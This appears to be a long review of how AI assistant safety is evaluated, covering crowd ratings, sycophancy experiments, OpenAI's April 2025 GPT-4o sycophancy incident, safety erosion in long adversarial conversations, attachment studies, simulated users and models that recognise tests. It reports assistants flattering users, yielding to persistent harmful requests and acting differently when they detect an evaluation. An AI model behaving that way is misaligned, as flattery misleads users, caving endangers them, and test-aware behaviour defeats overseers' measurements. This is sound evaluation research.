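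The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it weakens the finding about the evaluators less. The evaluators had the passage in front of them and were offered a bonus for correct answers, yet they still accepted most of the wrong answers when the argument was good enough. Today's assistants make fewer mistakes than those models did, but they write far better, so their remaining mistakes may be no easier to catch.

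More recent studies have looked at related problems without repeating either experiment. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers had people judge reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Participants' trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. Those who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Omissions were the hardest errors to detect. This matters for safety because dangerous advice often consists of true sentences with a warning left out, and readers who don't already know about the danger won't notice that the warning is missing.

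*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators often skimmed replies or looked for keywords instead of checking the argument. When a fluent answer contained a gap or a contradiction, they tended to fill it in or smooth it over themselves. These observations are qualitative, so they don't show how often this happens, but they suggest one way a confident style could hide errors.

### Harms that participants like

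More time or expertise may not help participants recognise unsafe behaviour when they enjoy the harmful part of a reply. The best-studied example is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so makes its replies less accurate or harms the users' interests.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants each talked with an assistant for eight turns about a real conflict from their past. Some got a version that endorsed what they had done, and others got one that disapproved. Afterwards, they rated on seven-point scales how right they had been, how willing they were to repair the relationship, and how good the assistant was.

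People who talked to the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they were in the right, by about one point, and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again. Many participants across the experiments called sycophantic assistants "objective", "fair" or "honest". Raters asked about trustworthiness would therefore have given a better score to the version that distorted their judgement.

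Nobody knows who was right in those 800 conflicts. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the disapproving assistant misled them. The other two experiments avoid this problem by using invented situations based on Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants imagined themselves in the poster's place and read a single reply. The sycophantic reply made them feel 43% to 62% more in the right than the critical one did, and they again rated it as better. Varying whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like didn't significantly change the effect on judgement, so a friendly tone was probably not the main cause.

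Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, with its ordinary behaviour and in three versions with special instructions: one that put accuracy before agreement, one that was mildly sycophantic, and one that was strongly so. A simulated user repeatedly pushed each version towards wrong answers. In a separate test, 200 Prolific participants each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version.

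| Version | Accuracy under pressure | How participants rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | Much like the sycophantic versions |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | Much like the ordinary version |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | Much like the ordinary version |

The similar ratings in the last three rows are as worrying as the low ratings in the first. Participants' ratings didn't reliably distinguish an assistant that gave the right answer under pressure 60% of the time from one that did so 9% of the time. But participants had little chance to notice the difference. They discussed opinions, while the accuracy test used factual questions, so the harmful behaviour may never have arisen in their chats. The accuracy-first version may also have disagreed unpleasantly, since the instructions changed both tone and content.

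Naveed and Fain found less harm from sycophancy than Cheng and colleagues did. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with every version of the assistant. In a second study, 198 people used the assistant for feedback on emails, and the finished emails were about equally good. Sycophancy may do more harm when someone asks whether they behaved badly than when they want help complaining about headphones.

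Preference for sycophancy isn't universal either. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without being told which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A majority vote would have picked the sycophantic assistant, even though almost half the participants preferred one of the other two.

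### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake with a product that 500 million people used every week. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the release, tests on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as maths, coding and personality generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the ratings, preferences and usage of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release specifically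 measured sycophancy.

Staff who specialised in the model's behaviour had also talked with it. Some felt that it was slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI put the favourable numbers ahead of these impressions and released the update because the users who tried it had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

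User approval may have influenced the result twice, in training and again in testing. OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If so, the company trained the model partly to please users and then tested whether it pleased them, so the A/B test could hardly have revealed the fault.

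OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to consider an early trial phase for volunteers. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help only with flattery that people tire of.

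The account comes from OpenAI, which made the mistake, and it gives no figures for the A/B test. It also contains some evidence that users can recognise faulty behaviour. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend after the release, and by Sunday it knew that something was wrong. An average approval score can be high even when a minority of users complain about the same fault, so reading the complaints may reveal problems that don't show in the average.

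### What lay people recognise well

OpenAI also notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A complaint is often better evidence than no complaint, because a participant who objects has at least noticed something. But complaints need checking too, since some raters of hotel advertisements marked correct passages as false.

People can notice some harms without expertise. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, agreement on whether a reply had refused a reasonable request was 0.94, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 for factual errors, which take work to check.

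Insults and ignored wishes should also be easy to recognise. If a woman tells an assistant that she doesn't want to discuss her weight and it brings up her weight in the next reply, she knows at once. She also knows whether a joke hurt her, which an expert reading the transcript can only guess. For harms that depend on a person's wishes or feelings, that person's own report is the best measure. The low respect ratings for Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant are therefore good evidence that people felt less respected, although they don't show that the assistant was less safe.

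Lay people can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello et al., 2026) reports three studies in which a total of 877 Prolific participants read conversations between a chatbot and someone else. In the second and third studies, some chatbots were instructed to be agreeable and flattering, and others to challenge the user. Participants answered specific questions, such as whether the chatbot had questioned the user's assumptions or shown excessive flattery. In the second study, the flattering chatbots scored an average of 4.09 for sycophancy on a five-point scale, and the challenging ones 2.70. The third study also found a clear difference.

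These readers had two advantages over the participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. They answered questions about what the chatbot did instead of how good it was, and the chatbot wasn't flattering them. The studies don't show which advantage mattered more. The chatbots were also told to behave in opposite ways, so subtler sycophancy may be much harder to spot.

Even in these studies, recognising sycophancy didn't always mean disliking it. Readers who thought a chatbot was trying to ingratiate itself trusted it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), but uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust (−0.01 and 0.02). Raters may therefore penalise obvious flattery but not quiet agreement. Yet in the work of Cheng and colleagues, it was endorsement of participants' actions that changed their judgement. A safety team would learn more by asking raters "Did the assistant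 question anything the user said?" than by asking whether it was trustworthy.

The table lists who is likely to recognise different harms. The rows on medical advice and insults are inferences, because none of these studies tested them directly.

| Kind of harm | The participant | A lay reader of the transcript | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult or contempt | Yes | Often, but must guess how it felt | The participant |
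| Ignoring a stated wish | Yes | Yes, if the wish appears in the transcript | The participant |
| Refusing a reasonable request | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Obvious flattery | Sometimes, but may enjoy it | Yes, if asked directly | Lay readers who answer specific questions |
| Endorsing a user's bad decision | Often not | Yes, if the endorsement is clear | Lay readers for the behaviour; a randomised comparison for its effect |
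| Confident factual error | Often not | Often not | Someone with time and a reliable source |
| Wrong dose or missing warning | Rarely | Rarely | A doctor or pharmacist |
| Program that fails in unusual cases | Not reliably, even with experience | Rarely | A programmer with thorough tests |
| Harm that appears after the session | Not at the time | No | The participant at a later follow-up, compared with a control group |

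## Short sessions and artificial tasks

Even a perfect rater can't report harm that develops after the session ends, and some of the most serious harms attributed to chatbots reportedly took weeks or months to develop. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) cites a lawsuit over an adolescent who reportedly formed a months-long attachment to a Character.AI chatbot and later died by suicide, and press reports of a user in Belgium who died after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which alleges that a teenager began using ChatGPT for homework, came to confide in it and eventually asked it for help with suicide. These legal and press accounts don't establish that the chatbots caused the deaths, but a 15-minute paid session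 could neither confirm nor rule out such harm.

A study can be too short in two ways. It may end a conversation after six turns when the assistant would have behaved differently in the fortieth, or it may observe only one conversation when the harm comes from talking to the assistant every day. Separate experiments have examined these problems, and the evidence for the second is stronger.

### Most real conversations are short too

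Crowd sessions aren't unusually short when counted in turns. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports conversation lengths in two public collections. WildChat has conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT, and ShareChat has ones that users of several assistants made public.

| Collection and assistant | Median turns | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, ChatGPT | 2 | 3.3 |
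| ShareChat, ChatGPT | 3 | 7.5 |
| ShareChat, Gemini | 3 | 11.2 |
| ShareChat, Grok | 3 | 6.2 |
| ShareChat, Perplexity | 1 | 1.6 |

HUMAINE's median of six turns is at least twice any of these medians. Customer service chats are also short. In the real chats that *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) analyses, customers typically sent three messages, and 24.3% sent only one.

None of these collections is a random sample of real use. People may share a conversation because it was unusually long or funny, and WildChat's users came to a research site for free access. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) measures length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Nearly 60% of WildChat conversations have fewer than 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words), but most conversations collected for *ThoughtTrace* have between 2,000 and 5,000, and some have more than 10,000. Typical real conversations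 may therefore be longer than the older public collections suggest.

The medians also don't reflect the long conversations, which pull the means well above them. As an invented example, suppose that nine conversations last three turns each and the tenth lasts 48. The median is 3 and the mean is 7.5, the same as for the shared ChatGPT conversations, and the long conversation contains 64% of the turns. A study that stopped every conversation after six turns would capture all nine short ones but only 33 of the 75 turns. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but a crowd session can match the typical conversation and still miss much of what an assistant writes.

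Prompts also differ. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that conversations on a public voting site for AI search tools had about as many turns as those in WildChat, but WildChat's prompts were roughly ten times as long. Part of the gap exists because people type less into a search tool. Crowdworkers told to chat also have little reason to paste in a contract or a long personal email.

Topics are harder to compare because researchers classify them differently. In about one in ten HUMAINE conversations, participants sought personal advice. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, dependence and similar states. They concentrated on spoken conversations. Most users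 talked in a neutral or practical way, while a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signs.

A crowd study would easily miss these heavy users, or include them only on a day when they ask about something like recipes. Most crowd studies also use typed chat. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in speech as in text. A text-only study therefore leaves out many of the conversations in which an assistant could exploit or mishandle a user's feelings. Because users chose whether to speak or type, the difference doesn't prove that speaking makes people more emotional.

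### Behaviour later in a conversation

A long conversation gives an assistant more chances to fail. If each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful reply is about 0.6% over six turns and 4.9% over fifty. A developer could report the failure rate per turn so that readers can calculate the risk for longer conversations, provided that late replies are as safe as early ones.

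*EUDAIMONIA* tests whether assistants follow a set of social rules, such as not flattering users, not claiming to have a body or a childhood, and not presenting themselves as a replacement for human company. Most of it consists of 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from WildChat because they tend to provoke violations. For a second test, Huang and colleagues found 229 WildChat conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no rules but a later one did.

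They then gave 16 newer models the real conversation up to each user message and had each model write the next reply. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the results. xAI's Grok 4.7 had the lowest violation rate in both tests, but it still broke at least one rule in 39% of the conversations, compared with 32% when replying to only the opening messages. All 15 models that were given both tests had a higher violation rate in the conversations.

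This increase is partly because more replies give a model more chances to break a rule. The researchers selected the 229 conversations because a later reply had failed, so the sample doesn't show how often later replies fail in ordinary use. The models also continued conversations in which ChatGPT had written the earlier replies, so the test can't show how a model's own early behaviour affects what it does later. It does show that a first reply that breaks no rules is weak evidence about the third or fourth. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which most human-like behaviours, such as claims to have feelings, first appeared after several turns.

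Salmani and Lewis followed conversations for much longer. They tested three openly available models against a simulated user, which was a second copy of the model under test. In each conversation, the simulated user kept pursuing one of two harmful requests, which concerned either weapons or medical advice that should come from a professional. An automatic classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

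The table gives the share of replies labelled safe at different depths. Depth counts the messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st.

| Model and request | First turn | Sixth turn | 51st turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
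| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Averaged over the six rows, the safe share fell from 96% to 49% by the sixth turn, then to about 31% over the next 45 turns. Most of the decline happened within the length of a typical HUMAINE session. HUMAINE participants probably would not have seen it, because few people who are paid to chat keep asking for something the assistant has already refused. For this kind of failure, the user's persistence may matter more than the number of turns a study allows.

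Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length itself causes the decline, since the number of turns, the repeated requests and the assistant's earlier concessions all grow together. One explanation they consider is that the simulated user became more aggressive. The classifier labelled a growing share of that user's messages as safe while the assistant's replies kept getting worse, which is some evidence against this explanation. But an innocent-looking follow-up question can still serve a harmful aim, and the classifier might label it safe.

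Two requests, three fairly small models and one classifier are too few to estimate how often long conversations go wrong in general. The classifier may also count some medical answers as unsafe that a doctor would accept. The result is best read as proof that a first-turn score can be very misleading about how a model responds to a determined user.

OpenAI has reported a similar weakness in ChatGPT. In August 2025, its *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The admission is more credible because OpenAI had reason to avoid it, but the company did not publish how often this happens.

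OpenAI's later figures are hard to interpret. After an update to GPT-5 in October 2025, OpenAI put reliability in longer, challenging conversations at over 95%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI said another update had improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. If the 50% is a relative gain, the score before that update was at most 67%, well below 95%, so the second test must have been much harder or counted something else. Both figures may be accurate, but neither measures how often ChatGPT fails in the long conversations its users actually have.

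### Four weeks with the same assistant

Repeated use, like extra turns, gives an assistant more chances to fail. If an assistant fails in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, someone who has one conversation a day has about a 31% chance of encountering at least one failure within a year. Repeated use may also change the user, and researchers can't estimate that effect by extrapolating from single sessions.

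*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on this. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer, "relationship-seeking" versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of their own and told users more about them over time.

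The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults matched to the census and randomly assigned each to one version. Participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics or debate British policy, and to an assistant with or without access to earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

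After every conversation, participants rated the assistant from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder, relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the colder ones had risen by 0.19, so people were getting tired of the first and used to the second.

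Meanwhile, one sign of attachment grew. Participants' weekly ratings of how sad they felt when conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and more steeply for the warmer ones. Much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Another sign, how understood participants felt, fell over the weeks, especially for the warmer versions. Participants who talked about personal matters relied on the assistant more than those who debated policy did, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth.

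The next table compares the warm versions' effects on people after one conversation and after a month. Each figure is the difference, in points out of 100, between participants who had a relationship-seeking version and those who had a relationship-avoiding one.

| Outcome at the end of the month | One conversation | Four weeks of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 1.3 (not significant) | 5.8 |
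| Belief that AI is conscious | 0.9 (not significant) | 4.9 |

A developer who ran only the single session would have found that people enjoyed the warmer assistant more and that it had no clear lasting effect on them. After a month, regular users still found it more engaging, but by a much smaller margin, and it had changed their intentions and beliefs about AI.

Kirk and colleagues also wanted a measure that didn't depend on what people said about their feelings, so they let participants choose to spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the assistant. After four weeks, 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation, which would put the single-conversation figure at roughly 28%. Participants who said goodbye also reported much more sadness about the separation than those who didn't (66 points against 36), though some people say goodbye to a machine out of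 politeness.

People were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or a month of them, so comparisons between the two groups, including the goodbye figures, could reflect differences in who signed up. The comparison between the first and twentieth sessions is safer because it follows the same people within each randomly assigned version.

The researchers also classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at separation rose while their liking fell. This isn't a diagnosis, and some people will fit the pattern by chance because ratings vary from week to week. The difference between assistants is more meaningful. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern.

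The experiment found no measurable effect of relationship-seeking on emotional or social health. The warm versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but by less each time. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with a similar result. Students felt less negative after talking to a supportive chatbot than after writing a one-sentence diary entry, but only those who texted with another student were less lonely at the end of the trial. In both trials, asking people how they felt right after a session would have overstated the chatbot's benefits.

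Although other ratings changed over the month, participants found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout. Helpfulness ratings changed for only one topic. People who discussed personal matters found the assistant less helpful with each session.

### Why heavy users fare worse

In another four-week trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to type or speak to ChatGPT and to have different kinds of conversation. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition.

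The association between heavy use and loneliness does not establish that one caused the other, because the researchers randomised the type of chat but let participants decide how long to spend on it. Someone who was already lonely may have talked to ChatGPT for half an hour a day because nobody else was around, and would have been lonely at the end with or without it. Adjusting for loneliness at the start only partly solves this, because a participant whose relationship ended in the second week could have become both lonelier and a heavier user.

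Comparing people who spent the same amount of time doesn't solve the problem either. Phang and colleagues, who describe the same trial, report better well-being among voice users after controlling for time spent with the chatbot. But the assigned version can affect how long people use it. If voice tends to keep people talking, 20 minutes a day is fairly ordinary for a voice user, but only an unusually keen text user would stay that long. Controlling for time then means comparing different kinds of people, even though the original groups were alike.

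Some evidence suggests that loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less connected to others went on to use social chatbots more. Increased use also predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not a significant fall in a broader measure of social connection. The analyses were exploratory, and the study didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot.

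The trial by Fang and colleagues found no significant effect, but every group used ChatGPT, so the trial compared ways of using a chatbot and couldn't show what would have happened without one. The result makes a large difference between those ways unlikely over four weeks in a general sample. It is much weaker evidence about the heaviest users, who are few in any sample of a thousand and seem to account for much of the emotional use.

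### Nothing at stake

Even a month of sessions is artificial if the researchers decide what people talk about. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared 89 people recruited through Prolific, who used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for five weeks, with 60 others who carried on as usual. The first group had to spend at least ten minutes a day on subjects such as relationship problems, work stress or physical symptoms. Their reported attachment to the AI rose by 33 percentage points more than the comparison group's.

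But one of the suggested tasks was to try to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the assistant. Some of the growth in attachment may therefore show only that people did what they were asked, or reported that they had. The result still shows that attachment can form when it is encouraged, but it can't be used to estimate how many ordinary users become attached.

Chandra and colleagues also repeatedly reminded participants that staff could read their conversations and told them not to reveal who they were. These precautions were right, but they also make participants less likely to mention the details that make a conversation risky, such as an affair, debt or drinking. An assistant that does well under these conditions may therefore still respond badly when someone describes the whole problem.

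Invented problems also remove the consequences of the assistant's answers. Suppose a crowdworker who doesn't take antidepressants is told to ask about coming off them. If the assistant refuses to suggest a schedule, she can move on to the next question and still be paid, whereas a real patient may come back five times with more details and more distress. If the assistant suggests a dangerous schedule, the crowdworker loses nothing by accepting it, whereas a patient might call a pharmacist because something sounds wrong. An invented task can therefore hide failures that appear only under pressure, and it can also exaggerate the harm a bad answer would cause.

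Researchers can make some of the stakes real without putting anyone in danger. Cheng and colleagues had participants discuss real conflicts from their past, which people remember in detail and care about. The optional goodbye in the study by Kirk and colleagues required participants to give up a little of their own time. Both methods are better than role play for studying judgement and attachment. Neither comes close to the stakes of an emergency, and a study that put participants in real danger would rightly fail ethical review.

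### Whether the assistant can recognise a test

An artificial test can also change how the assistant behaves. If a model can distinguish tests from real use and responds more carefully in tests, even a well-recruited crowd will underestimate how often it fails in real use.

Current models can often tell test transcripts from real ones when researchers ask them to. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts in which the best of nine leading models scored 0.83. The score is the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. In tasks where the model worked as an agent, the best score was 0.95.

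A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one in the middle of a conversation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models as they processed prompts from tests and from real use. For each model, a classifier could separate the two kinds of prompt with a score above 0.7. A model may therefore encode the difference without mentioning it, although this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

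The evidence on behaviour is less consistent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which Abdelnabi and Salem strengthened or weakened models' internal signs of being tested. This changed how safely the models behaved, but the size and even the direction of the change differed between models, so developers can't apply a standard correction. If an assistant recognised half of all test sessions and never failed in those, a true failure rate of 2% would appear as 1%. Another assistant might fail more often when it recognised a test, which would make its measured failure rate too high.

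None of these studies examined ordinary crowd sessions, which may be harder to recognise as tests than automated evaluations are, because real people write the messages. Assigned scenarios probably weaken that advantage. If 300 people ask about the same fictional colleague in much the same words, their messages will resemble a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that if the tasks in a test match those in real use, any suspicion they arouse will also arise in real use, so the results remain representative. This is a good argument for letting participants bring their own requests, but it doesn't help with rare and dangerous requests, which look suspicious partly because they are rare.

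### Where short sessions are enough

A developer could reasonably reply that most conversations end within a few turns, so short sessions measure what most users experience. This is right for several kinds of behaviour. An assistant can insult people, refuse reasonable requests or get common facts wrong in its first reply. A customer service bot that answers one question per customer can be tested in one turn, if someone competent checks the answer.

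Some social failures also appear immediately when users write the right kind of message. The 26 models tested on the opening messages in *EUDAIMONIA* broke the rule on disclosing that they are AI in 63% of the relevant checks and the rule on flattery in 54%. The researchers chose those messages to provoke violations, so these aren't everyday rates, but they show that finding such faults doesn't take a month. For these behaviours, a developer would learn more from a wider range of opening messages than from longer conversations.

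Short tests can also be adequate for comparing assistants. The ranking of models on opening messages largely carried over to the longer *EUDAIMONIA* conversations, with a correlation of 0.73, and the two best models were the same. The short test was less reliable just below the top. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth to 11th and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often in the longer conversations. These conversations had at most five turns, so the ranking could change again over fifty turns.

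Helpfulness can also reasonably be measured in a single session, since the comparison between warm and cold assistants changed little over the month. A single session isn't enough to measure engagement, attachment, reliance or beliefs about whether AI is conscious. Testing refusals of dangerous requests requires a user who keeps asking. Testing for some risks requires at least two conversations, because the risk is clear only when they are read together, as with a sad message on Monday and a practical question on Thursday.

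Short crowd sessions miss long conversations, just as a study can miss some users. If usage records show that 10% of an assistant's conversations continue past the sixth turn, finding almost no failures in six-turn sessions isn't enough to claim fewer than 1 failure in 200 overall. The developer would also need evidence that fewer than about 5% of the longer conversations fail.

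## Agreement with simulated users, model judges and experts

Developers who distrust crowd ratings can instead measure safety by having a language model play the user (a user simulator), having another model grade the replies (a model judge), or giving the transcripts to outside readers or experts. Researchers usually defend these substitutes by showing that their ratings agree with people's, but two methods, like two human raters, can agree because they share a bias.

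### Simulated users

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can stand in for users. The researchers paid 107 Mechanical Turk workers to solve maths problems or write documents, such as emails, with the help of nine models. The workers held 909 conversations and rated the assistant in each from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in the same tasks and rated the assistants.

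When the researchers told GPT-4o only to act as the user, it wrote long, polite messages. Its tutoring messages averaged about 88 words, compared with 16 for the workers. Giving the simulator a profile of a real worker's habits, such as how long their messages were and how often they asked for clarification, reduced the average to about 24 words. The rank correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document creation. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, and a real one cost more than five dollars.

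Each correlation comes from only 27 averages, one for each combination of model and difficulty level or document type, so it doesn't show that a simulator can predict what happens in a single session. GPT-4o also wrote the profiles from the same conversations that the simulators were supposed to match. A developer testing a new assistant could reuse old profiles, but wouldn't yet have conversations with that assistant from which to write new ones.

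Some of the disagreement came from how GPT-4o rated conversations rather than how it simulated users. When it rated the workers' own conversations, the correlations were 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for document creation. Replacing real conversations with simulated ones therefore lowered the correlation by 0.06 in tutoring but by 0.19 in document creation, where users bring more of their own material.

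The workers often disagreed with each other too. When two of them happened to get the same topic and assistant, they gave different ratings in 78.5% of 186 pairs in document creation and 85.3% of 34 pairs in tutoring. Many of these differences were a single point, but 42% of the document pairs and 56% of the tutoring pairs were more than one point apart. In 35% of the tutoring pairs, one worker reached the right answer and the other didn't. Both ratings in a pair can be accurate, because the same assistant can help one person and fail another. Using only one simulated user or one crowdworker per task would hide this variation.

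Later studies found larger gaps between simulated and real users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 Prolific participants played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents. The same agent, which used GPT-5.2, then handled the same tasks with 31 simulators playing the customers. The table compares the participants' messages with those of one simulator.

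| Share of user messages | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29% | 1% |
| Polite | 15% | 49% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7% | 15% |
| Switching to a new approach | 8% | 19% |

Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers before the agent asked, and they rarely got angry. The agent failed 36.4% of tasks with people but as few as 22.2% with simulators, so a developer using the most lenient simulator would have missed about two in five failures. The agent failed more often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with people themselves, probably because those models followed the task instructions badly. When the researchers told one simulator how simulators differed from people, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but the overall match got worse.

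Simulated users can also match some groups of people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) selected 18 τ-bench shopping tasks on which an agent's success rate with simulated users averaged 50%. With American participants who spoke Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, close to the simulated average. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% for Standard American English speakers and 33.4% for African American Vernacular English speakers, although the latter figure comes from 22 people. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, changing only the model that simulated the user moved the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

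Simulated users weren't easier on every task. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with real people. Part of this gap is due to chance, because an agent that succeeds on a task 30% of the time will still fail five attempts in a row about 17% of the time.

Simulated users have their clearest advantage in studies that would be unethical to run with crowdworkers. When a model plays a suicidal user, nobody is in danger. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) used simulated users with ten profiles to produce 90 conversations with three assistants. Clinicians rated the simulated users' realism, giving a median of 4 out of 5 for how they presented their problems and 3 for how they communicated.

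The simulated users often did not behave as specified. The clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, and nearly all the mismatches were rated lower than intended. Their ratings of how openly the user disclosed distress matched only 36.5% of the time, and about half of the mismatches were rated more open than intended. A developer could therefore believe it had tested an assistant on someone who only hints at suicide, when the simulated user had mentioned it outright. Crowd conversations can have a similar problem when participants secretly use a chatbot to write their messages.

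### What changes when people use the model

Many tests give the model a complete question, with no user involved. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much this changes the result. It used 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, and compared how well two models answered alone with how well people answered when they could chat with the models. The main study had 650 Prolific workers, who earned ten cents for each correct answer.

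Without a user involved, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than Meta's small Llama 3.1. The gap fell to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves. People often gave the model less information than the full question, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in maths. But they also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more of them.

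A model's accuracy on a question poorly predicted how accurately people answered it with the model's help. The correlation was about 0.45, whereas it would have been at least 0.88 if the two had measured the same thing. Training a user simulator on part of the data raised its correlation with people's accuracy on other questions by more than 0.2. Simulators can therefore improve by learning from real conversations, but this requires collecting those conversations first.

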